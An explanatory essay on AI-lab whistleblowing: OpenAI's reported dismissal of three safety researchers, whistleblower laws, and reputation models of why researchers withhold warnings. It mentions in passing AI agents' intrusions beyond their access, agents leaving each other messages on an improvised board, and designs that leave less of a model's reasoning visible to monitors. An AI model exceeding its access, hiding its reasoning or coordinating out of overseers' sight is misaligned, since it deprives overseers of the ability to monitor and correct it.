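On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is over whom they talked to and how. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account from both sides.

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. It argued that companies should preserve people's ability to read this reasoning, because it can reveal what a model is about to do. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models think longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies should not adopt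 such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one and discussed it with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. OpenAI had made Korbak its main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help interpret the logs. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

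On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. They deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

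The researchers say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak wrote that a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

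OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also says it had not approved Signal for such conversations, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could show whether a leak took place.

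OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. The case does not implicate the three researchers, but it makes a strict investigation easier to understand.

In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to protect open discussion with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that it is contradictory for a company to promise to share information with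 evaluators and then dismiss people for allegedly doing so. But if the three used private channels to avoid the company's controls, OpenAI could have welcomed METR and dismissed the three without contradicting itself.

At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what information the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to internal models, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but so far it has not. OpenAI can still withhold material from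 the evaluators, though, and access is less useful if staff are afraid to talk to them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid both to speak to outsiders and to raise safety concerns.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell the motive

An outsider can often establish that an employee raised a concern and that the company later dismissed her, but establishing retaliation also requires knowing what the company would have done if she had stayed silent. Safety researchers who campaign for openness talk to more outsiders than their colleagues do, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule and attract more suspicion when something leaks. If the company dismisses one of them, those contacts can look like grounds for the dismissal, or like what the company wanted to punish when it gave another reason.

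A company's public explanation for dismissing an employee who spoke out is weak evidence of whether the dismissal was retaliation. Suppose a reader thinks retaliation and a response to real misconduct are equally likely. The company would say in either case that the employee had broken its rules, so the statement should not change the reader's estimate. A refusal to give details is only slightly more informative. If 90% of retaliating companies would refuse to give written reasons, but so would 60% of companies with a real case because their lawyers advise it, a refusal raises the probability of retaliation from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. These percentages are invented, but a company with a sound case does have legal and ethical reasons to keep details of an employee's conduct private.

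The dismissals would look like retaliation if OpenAI had tolerated disappearing messages among staff who never criticised it, but only the company knows how it treated other employees. It may also have had mixed motives or made an honest mistake. Balesni himself said that part of him wished the explanation were a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

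Earlier cases at OpenAI ended in the same uncertainty. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Repeated cases like these may reasonably make outsiders suspicious, but a company with many outspoken safety researchers will also dismiss some of them for ordinary reasons.

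Whistleblower laws address this difficulty by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. In California, an employee needs to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. For some reports, California courts also presume retaliation if the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, unless the employer offers evidence of another reason. Balesni discussed his proposal with colleagues in August and was dismissed on 1 October, within the 90 days, but he would still have to show that the law protects such discussions.

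### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for patterns in whistleblowing cases from other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 details about each case, which usually took between an hour and a half and three hours.

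The sources often left details unclear, so the results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was unknown, so the share with one is between 50% and 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
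| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | at least 87% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Had to overcome social pressure | 47–77% |

At least nine in ten of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Most acted within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years.

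These figures do not give the chance that a person who reports wrongdoing will suffer retaliation, because they cover only famous, successful cases. Suppose 200 employees report a danger. In 150 cases, managers fix the problem quietly and punish 10% of the employees who reported it, or 15 people. The other 50 cases reach the newspapers, and companies punish 60% of those employees, or 30 people. The overall rate is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, but a researcher who samples from the newspapers finds 60%. The selection can also make retaliation look rarer than it is, because a person whose employer fires her and whose warning nobody believes may never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

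The sample also cannot show what makes people speak out. Almost all of these whistleblowers had moral motives, but colleagues who stayed silent may have had them too. Researchers would have to compare the two groups to learn whether moral motives make the difference. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to record what colleagues did, but found too little information to publish. The sample is also small enough for chance to matter. Even if it were representative, finding retaliation in 17 of 30 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

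The finding on moral motives has some outside support. A 2010 study of 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies for defrauding the government, and who stood to receive a share of the money recovered, found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported health problems from stress.

The most useful result for AI may be that doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation. A law against retaliation does not help an employee who expects her warning to be ignored. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, months before the Hugging Face break-in two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. An employee who hears that answer may reasonably conclude that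 a second warning would achieve nothing.

### Dangers that break no law

California is the most important state for AI whistleblowers because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law or regulation to the government or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. It also bars employers from adopting rules that prevent such reports.

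Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of an employee who finds that users can trick a model into helping them make biological weapons. If the company legally releases the model anyway, section 1102.5 does not stop it from firing her for telling the government.

An employee may also be unable to tell whether a danger is illegal. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusions, alleging that the company had broken state unfair competition law and created a continuing threat to public safety. OpenAI denies that it neglected safety. An engineer who worried about test security in May would have had to guess whether a court might later agree with the state. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, but few engineers could make that judgment without a lawyer.

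Some laws avoid this problem by protecting reports of danger directly. Illinois and New York protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and a federal law uses similar words for government employees. This standard fits documented facts better than judgments. A test result showing that a model helps people make a weapon describes a specific danger, but a researcher's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone probably does not.

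### What SB 53 and the European rules cover

SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, extended protection to employees who report some dangers even when no other law is broken. An employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

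The bioweapon example would qualify, but a model that gave terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives probably would not, even if it put hundreds of lives at risk. LawAI objected to this gap in the draft, but the final law still lists only unconventional weapons.

SB 53 also limits this protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may fall outside it. Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague who has authority to investigate and fix the problem, but not to journalists or outside safety organisations. So even if the three researchers dismissed in October proved that OpenAI had punished them for talking to METR, SB 53 would not clearly protect those conversations. Balesni's discussions with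 an executive would fit the law better, if he could show that he was reporting a specific catastrophic danger.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2026. It covers a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and colleagues who help someone report. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive reply within three months. People may go directly to the authorities, and they may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason.

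The European rules protect reports of law-breaking. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, a report that a developer is ignoring such a risk may qualify. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office after reporting. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law may not be able to stop an American company from firing her.

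### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and none of them deals with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a superior, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress, and could not sign these rights away in advance.

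Under the bill, a whistleblower who proved retaliation could get her job back, along with double her lost pay, interest and other damages. If the engineer with $280,000 in salary and $840,000 in unvested equity spent a year out of work and never recovered the equity, she would lose $1.12 million. Double pay based on salary alone would give her $560,000, half her loss. If the court also counted the $280,000 in equity that would have vested that year, she would get $1.12 million, equal to her loss. The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts have disagreed about how to treat unvested shares. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that the bill should name equity.

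Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify other gaps. It wouldn't stop an employer from threatening someone's visa, and it wouldn't protect an outside evaluator from the developer whose models she tests, because she works for a separate organisation and is not herself the developer's employee or contractor. Because the bill refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could cite almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for companies that retaliate.

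Narrow wording has undermined whistleblower laws before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress changed the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
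|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | employees | suspected violations of any law | in force |
| SB 53 | frontier developers' safety staff | catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | in force since January 2026 |
| EU directive with the AI Act | employees, contractors, job applicants and others | breaches of the AI Act | in force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | employees and independent contractors | AI-related violations of federal law; security weaknesses; substantial and specific dangers | not yet law |

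In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in late November and hoped to pass it by the end of the year. If the final text leaves out the amendment, Grassley's bill will expire with the current Congress in early January and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,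 2026), but that does not guarantee the bill a vote, even with supporters in both parties.

### Why protection should not depend on company policy

Lawmakers could instead protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. This is attractive because the policy often says in detail what the company should do, so an investigator can check whether it did. Releasing a model without a promised test may break a company's policy without breaking any law.

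If the law protects employees only when they report that a company broke its own policy, the company controls what they can safely report, because it writes the policy. Suppose one developer promises 20 specific tests before each launch and another promises only to "test appropriately". If both run 18 tests, an employee of the first can report two broken promises and claim protection, while an employee of the second has no broken promise to report. Employees at the company with the weakest policy therefore get the least protection, even though they need it most. The more careful developer also faces more complaints, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises.

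SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by protecting staff who report a developer's failure to do so. A developer therefore cannot avoid such reports by having no framework, though it can still write a vague one. Also protecting reports of serious danger, whatever the company has promised, weakens the incentive to be vague. A legal minimum for the framework's contents would weaken it further.

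### Does protection increase reporting?

The best evidence that people respond to the cost of retaliation comes from ordinary workplaces. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied workplace safety complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an American regulator. They used changes in unemployment benefits, which affect the cost of losing a job but not how dangerous the work is. States raise their benefits at different times and by different amounts, so the researchers could compare workplaces in states where benefits had become more generous with workplaces elsewhere. They found that more generous benefits led to more complaints.

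Unemployment benefits reduce L, the loss from retaliation, in the inequality for the choice to disclose (B + pR > qL + K). The study therefore supports back pay, legal aid and protection for equity more directly than it supports a ban on retaliation, which is meant to reduce q, the chance of retaliation. It also gives some reason to think that fear, and not just indifference, keeps workers quiet.

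The result may not fully apply to AI companies. Unemployment benefits replace a large part of a factory worker's wage but a tiny part of an AI engineer's pay, so a remedy for engineers would have to be far larger to have a similar effect. OSHA also has inspectors who can visit a factory and see whether a machine lacks a guard. Even if compensated for lost wages, an employee of an AI company who reports that a new design makes models harder to monitor may find that no official has the authority or expertise to investigate.

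Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 has increased reporting by AI employees. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret because there were also many more incidents to report in 2026. A law can discourage reporting if the first people to rely on it lose their cases. Clear protection for a few channels may also lead staff to assume that every other conversation about risks is forbidden.

### Reporting inside the company

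Most employees would rather have a problem fixed than expose it publicly, and a manager can fix it faster than a court can. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses.

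Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), examined records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This suggests that many internal reports are often a sign of a healthy company, though well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. A developer should therefore not treat a lack of reports as evidence that it has no problems.

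Two episodes at OpenAI show how internal reporting can fail. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, the company commissioned an investigation, but The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. An anonymous form might have helped them. It might not have helped in the second episode, in which employees could reach the right people but doubted that it made a difference. Staff warned management and the board about weak internal security even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some concluded that managers cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic, according to UA.News. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work.

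Internal reporting also shows managers who is worried, which makes that employee an obvious suspect if the same information later appears in a newspaper. An employee who expects the company to ignore her may therefore be safer going straight to a regulator, which section 1102.5, SB 53 and the European directive all allow.

In 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups and researchers, led by AIWI, began campaigning for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. At the time OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its policy in full. Published policies would let job candidates compare employers and let lawyers find clauses that discourage reporting. The campaigners also want companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports, because a good policy is weak evidence of how managers behave.

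The October dismissals support that second demand. OpenAI's public policy promised not to retaliate against people who raise concerns, and the company maintains that it kept this promise. But its safety staff didn't know whether they could message an evaluator on Signal. Korbak wants companies to write down how employees may communicate with auditors. Such rules would protect staff who follow them and make it easier to recognise when a company dismisses one of them on a pretext.

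## Can reputation reward people who report bad news?

Laws can limit what an employee loses by reporting a danger, but they do not reward her for being right. Reputation might reward her if colleagues and employers thought better of people who bring bad news and offered them better work. Researchers care a lot about how others see them, and this reward would need no new law or fund. But economists have found several reasons why someone who wants to look competent or impartial may keep bad news to herself, even when her audience wants the truth.

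### Agreeing with colleagues

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputation sometimes copy other managers' decisions and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains the key assumption in *Reputational Herding*: smart people each get some information about the same truth, while others get unrelated noise. Smart people therefore tend to agree, so a person who contradicts a colleague looks less smart before anyone knows who is right.

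In an extreme version of this effect, two researchers assess whether an AI model is safe. Each has a 50% chance of being able. Able researchers all read the evidence the same way and are right 80% of the time, while the others are right half the time by chance. The audience believes both report what they see. The table gives the probability the audience assigns to the second researcher being able, once it learns whether the model is safe.

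| Second researcher | Turns out to be right | Turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

If both researchers are wrong, the second researcher's standing hardly falls from its original 50%, but if she alone is wrong, it falls sharply. If she alone is right, it barely rises. So if she sees a warning sign after her colleague has called the model safe, she has a lot to lose by mentioning it and little to gain.

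In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that people may follow the crowd even if able people do not tend to make the same mistakes. The first report also changes what the audience expects to hear, which can be enough to deter a second researcher from contradicting it. A safety team can reduce both effects by having everyone write down a judgment before hearing anyone else's.

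### Telling managers what they already believe

A researcher who works alone still has a manager who must judge her work. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers will conform to a supervisor's opinion if their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective assessment. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains why. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough impression of it. An employee can get a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's effort only by how close her estimate comes to his impression.

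For example, a manager might think there is a 5% chance that a new model would help criminals break into a bank, while an employee's careful study suggests 20%. If she guesses what he thinks, she may report 10%. He will consider her competent and think her study broadly confirms his view.

Stronger incentives do not solve this problem, because an employee whose bonus depends on the manager's assessment has more reason both to work hard and to agree with the manager. Prendergast found that a company may be better off giving up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. The problem is also worse for judgments than for documented facts, because a manager who doubts a fact can have someone check it.

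Conformity can also make managers harder to persuade. *Set Up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) argues that flattery and agreement from other managers and board members can make chief executives overconfident in their own judgment. High-status chief executives attract the most flattery, and the heads of the leading AI companies have very high status.

### When a true warning looks like bias

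People also worry about seeming biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person she advises. That person suspects she may always push for a particular decision. Morris showed that she may then avoid saying what a biased adviser would say, even when it is true.

Suppose executives think there is an 80% chance that a researcher is impartial and a 20% chance that she is an alarmist who would call any model unsafe. An impartial researcher is right 80% of the time and reports what she finds. If this researcher says "safe", the executives know she is impartial, because an alarmist would never say it. If she says "unsafe" and the model proves safe, their estimate of the chance that she is impartial falls from 80% to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.2) = 44%. Even if the model proves unsafe, their estimate falls to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.2) = 76%, because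 an alarmist is more likely than an impartial researcher to give that warning.

Even a researcher who isn't vain may hold back a warning today so that executives will listen to a more important one next year. But if she cares enough about her future influence, she will always say "safe", and the executives will learn nothing from her. Morris does not conclude that people should ignore reputation altogether, because it also makes biased advisers more careful and helps decision-makers recognise them. These benefits may outweigh the loss of honest advice.

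Different audiences are suspicious of different statements. At a safety non-profit, people may suspect a visitor from an AI company of defending her employer, so truthfully saying that a system is safe could damage her reputation more than a warning would. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take an unpopular position to improve their reputation. Listeners therefore cannot assume that an unpopular opinion is sincere.

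### When the danger is probably not real

Concern for reputation can distort experts' reports even when they have no colleagues to copy or boss to please, and nobody suspects them of bias. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts who want only to seem well informed. They found that such experts usually shade their reports towards what the audience already expects, because a surprising report looks more like a mistake.

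Suppose everyone knows that a new AI model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Able researchers read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and other researchers do so 50% of the time. The audience thinks a researcher is equally likely to be in either group and believes that she reports what she sees.

Suppose the truth never comes out. An able researcher sees a warning sign in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases, and a less able one in 50%. Reporting "unsafe" therefore lowers the audience's estimate that the researcher is able from 50% to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5) = 34%, while reporting "safe" raises it to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5) = 60%.

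It would help less than one might expect if the truth always came out. A correct report would then raise the estimate to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) = 61.5%, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) = 28.6%. But a researcher who has seen a warning sign and does not know whether she is able can expect to be right only 65% of the time, the average of 80% and 50%. From her point of view, the chance that the model is unsafe is now

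**(0.1 × 0.65) ÷ (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 17.1%**

She can work out what to expect from each report:

- "unsafe": 0.171 × 61.5% + 0.829 × 28.6% = 34%
- "safe": 0.829 × 61.5% + 0.171 × 28.6% = 56%

She does much better by saying "safe", even though the danger is now 17% likely, which might well be enough for a company to delay a launch. An audience that understands her incentives will ignore her report and keep its estimate of her ability at 50%. She then has no reason to lie, but the audience still doesn't learn about the warning sign.

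In this example, a researcher who sees a warning sign gains from reporting it only if the sign makes danger more likely than safety, which requires the audience to have put the danger above 35% beforehand. If the audience put it above 65%, a researcher who sees reassuring evidence will still say "unsafe". Researchers therefore gain from reporting honestly, whatever they see, only when the audience starts out quite uncertain, between 35% and 65%. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that experts can almost never be fully honest in equilibrium when evidence comes in many grades instead of two, though experts may still reveal something rough, such as whether the danger looks higher or lower than people expected.

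The effect also grows as more experts speak. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes experts who advise one after another while the audience becomes more certain. Suppose the audience in the example started by putting the chance of danger at 50%. After two researchers said "safe", it would put the chance at 22%, and a third researcher who saw a warning sign would do better for their reputation by saying "safe" too.

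This theory has some experimental support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had volunteers report on an uncertain fact to evaluators, who judged how well informed the volunteers were. As the theory predicts, the volunteers were more truthful when there was more uncertainty, but they also behaved in ways the theory does not explain.

### Track records and probabilities

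Even a researcher with a good track record can protect her reputation by withholding bad news. Suppose past successes have convinced the audience that she is 90% likely to be competent, so she can expect to read the evidence correctly 77% of the time. A warning sign then raises the chance of danger from 10% to 27%, but the model is still probably safe. After seeing that sign, she can expect the audience's estimate of her competence to fall to 82% if she says "unsafe", but only to 89% if she says "safe". Even if the audience were almost certain of her competence, honesty would be better for her reputation only if the audience put the danger between 20% and 80% before her report. The risk of a rare catastrophe will usually be below that range.

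Asking for probabilities helps because a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what the researcher knows. If she thinks a model has a 17% chance of being unsafe, "safe" is the better guess. If the company asks for a number instead, she can say 17%, and a colleague who saw reassuring evidence can say 6%. One model turning out to be safe does not prove that 17% was wrong, but over many forecasts the company can check whether about 17% of the models she rated at 17% were unsafe. It can also pay her by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives her the highest expected payment when she states the probability she actually believes.

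This works only if the audience judges her by her accuracy over many forecasts. If the audience sees any high number as a sign of poor judgment, "17%" will damage her reputation as much as "unsafe" did. Asking for beliefs can also encourage exaggeration. Able people learn more from evidence, so their beliefs move further from the common view. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who know their own ability may therefore overstate their beliefs to look more able. There will also be too few AI catastrophes to check forecasts of them, so a company would have to judge its researchers on forecasts about smaller questions and hope that the skill carries over.

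Money can also offset the damage to a researcher's reputation. In the worked example, a researcher who has seen a warning sign expects to lose 22 points of reputation by saying "unsafe" instead of "safe", while one who has seen reassuring evidence expects to lose 29 points. A bonus for saying "unsafe" would therefore lead both to report honestly if it were worth between 22 and 29 points to them. With a larger bonus, both would say "unsafe".

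### Warnings that nobody can prove right

The calculations so far have assumed that the truth either always comes out or never does. In practice, whether it comes out often depends on whether anyone listens. If a company heeds a researcher's warning and repairs the model, no disaster happens and her standing stays at 34%. If the company ignores her and the disaster happens, her standing rises to 62%, so her reputation gains most when her warning fails to prevent the disaster.

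People who prevent disasters sometimes get credit. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide from 1960 onwards because she was not satisfied with the evidence that it was safe. President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962, after the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in other countries. Americans could see from those cases what she had prevented. AI companies usually release a model in most of the world at about the same time, so a researcher who stops a launch can seldom point to a country where it went ahead.

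Credit also tends to come too late to affect a career. Kelsey waited about two years, but a researcher who warns about a danger in future AI systems may wait ten, while her manager decides on her promotion this year. That manager may have approved the launch she objects to. The manager and the colleagues whose references she will need may also own shares that would lose value if the launch were delayed. Beri and Baker studied 30 famous cases and identified hope of social standing as a motive in only 3%, while social pressure was a deterrent in 47–77%.

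### Results that nobody publishes

Scientists have a related problem with results that show no effect. Journals prefer striking findings, so researchers who need publications for their careers learn not to spend time on other results. This publication bias makes the published evidence differ from what researchers found.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments from their approval onwards. Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Researchers were also about 60 points more likely to write up strong results, so most of the missing findings never reached a journal editor.

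Drug companies provide a closer comparison with AI developers because they profit from the products they test. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues checked how medical journals had reported 74 trials in the American drug regulator's files. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator considered only 51% positive.

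In AI research, publication bias can make the danger look smaller or larger than it is. A company that finds that a safeguard does not work may publish nothing, which makes its models look safer than they are. But independent researchers who look for deception in a model and find none may also publish nothing. If 100 teams search a harmless model and five find deception by chance, journals might publish all five of those results and only 19 of the 95 null results. Readers would then see deception reported in 21% of the published studies, about four times the true false-alarm rate of 5%.

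Registered reports are the main remedy. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before collecting any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. A researcher can then earn a publication by investigating a good question carefully, even if the answer is unwelcome.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was confirmed in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The format probably does not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose it when they doubt a hypothesis, and many registered reports repeat studies whose findings others had questioned. But it is hard to believe that psychologists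 predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

Registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are, would be harder for AI researchers to use. Reviewing a plan can take months, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one they meant to test. Researchers also can't register a plan in advance for a danger they discover by accident, such as agents leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. And a company that controls its employees' papers can still block publication after a journal has promised to publish. A company and an outside evaluator could get much of the benefit by agreeing before a test that the evaluator will publish the result, whatever it is, within a fixed time.

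### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

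Many of Coxon's colleagues had been saying the same in private. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying", and another that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes Coxon saying that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist. Leahy has an interest in presenting the public debate as too calm, but the group chat messages support his claim. Morris's theory also predicts this kind of silence.

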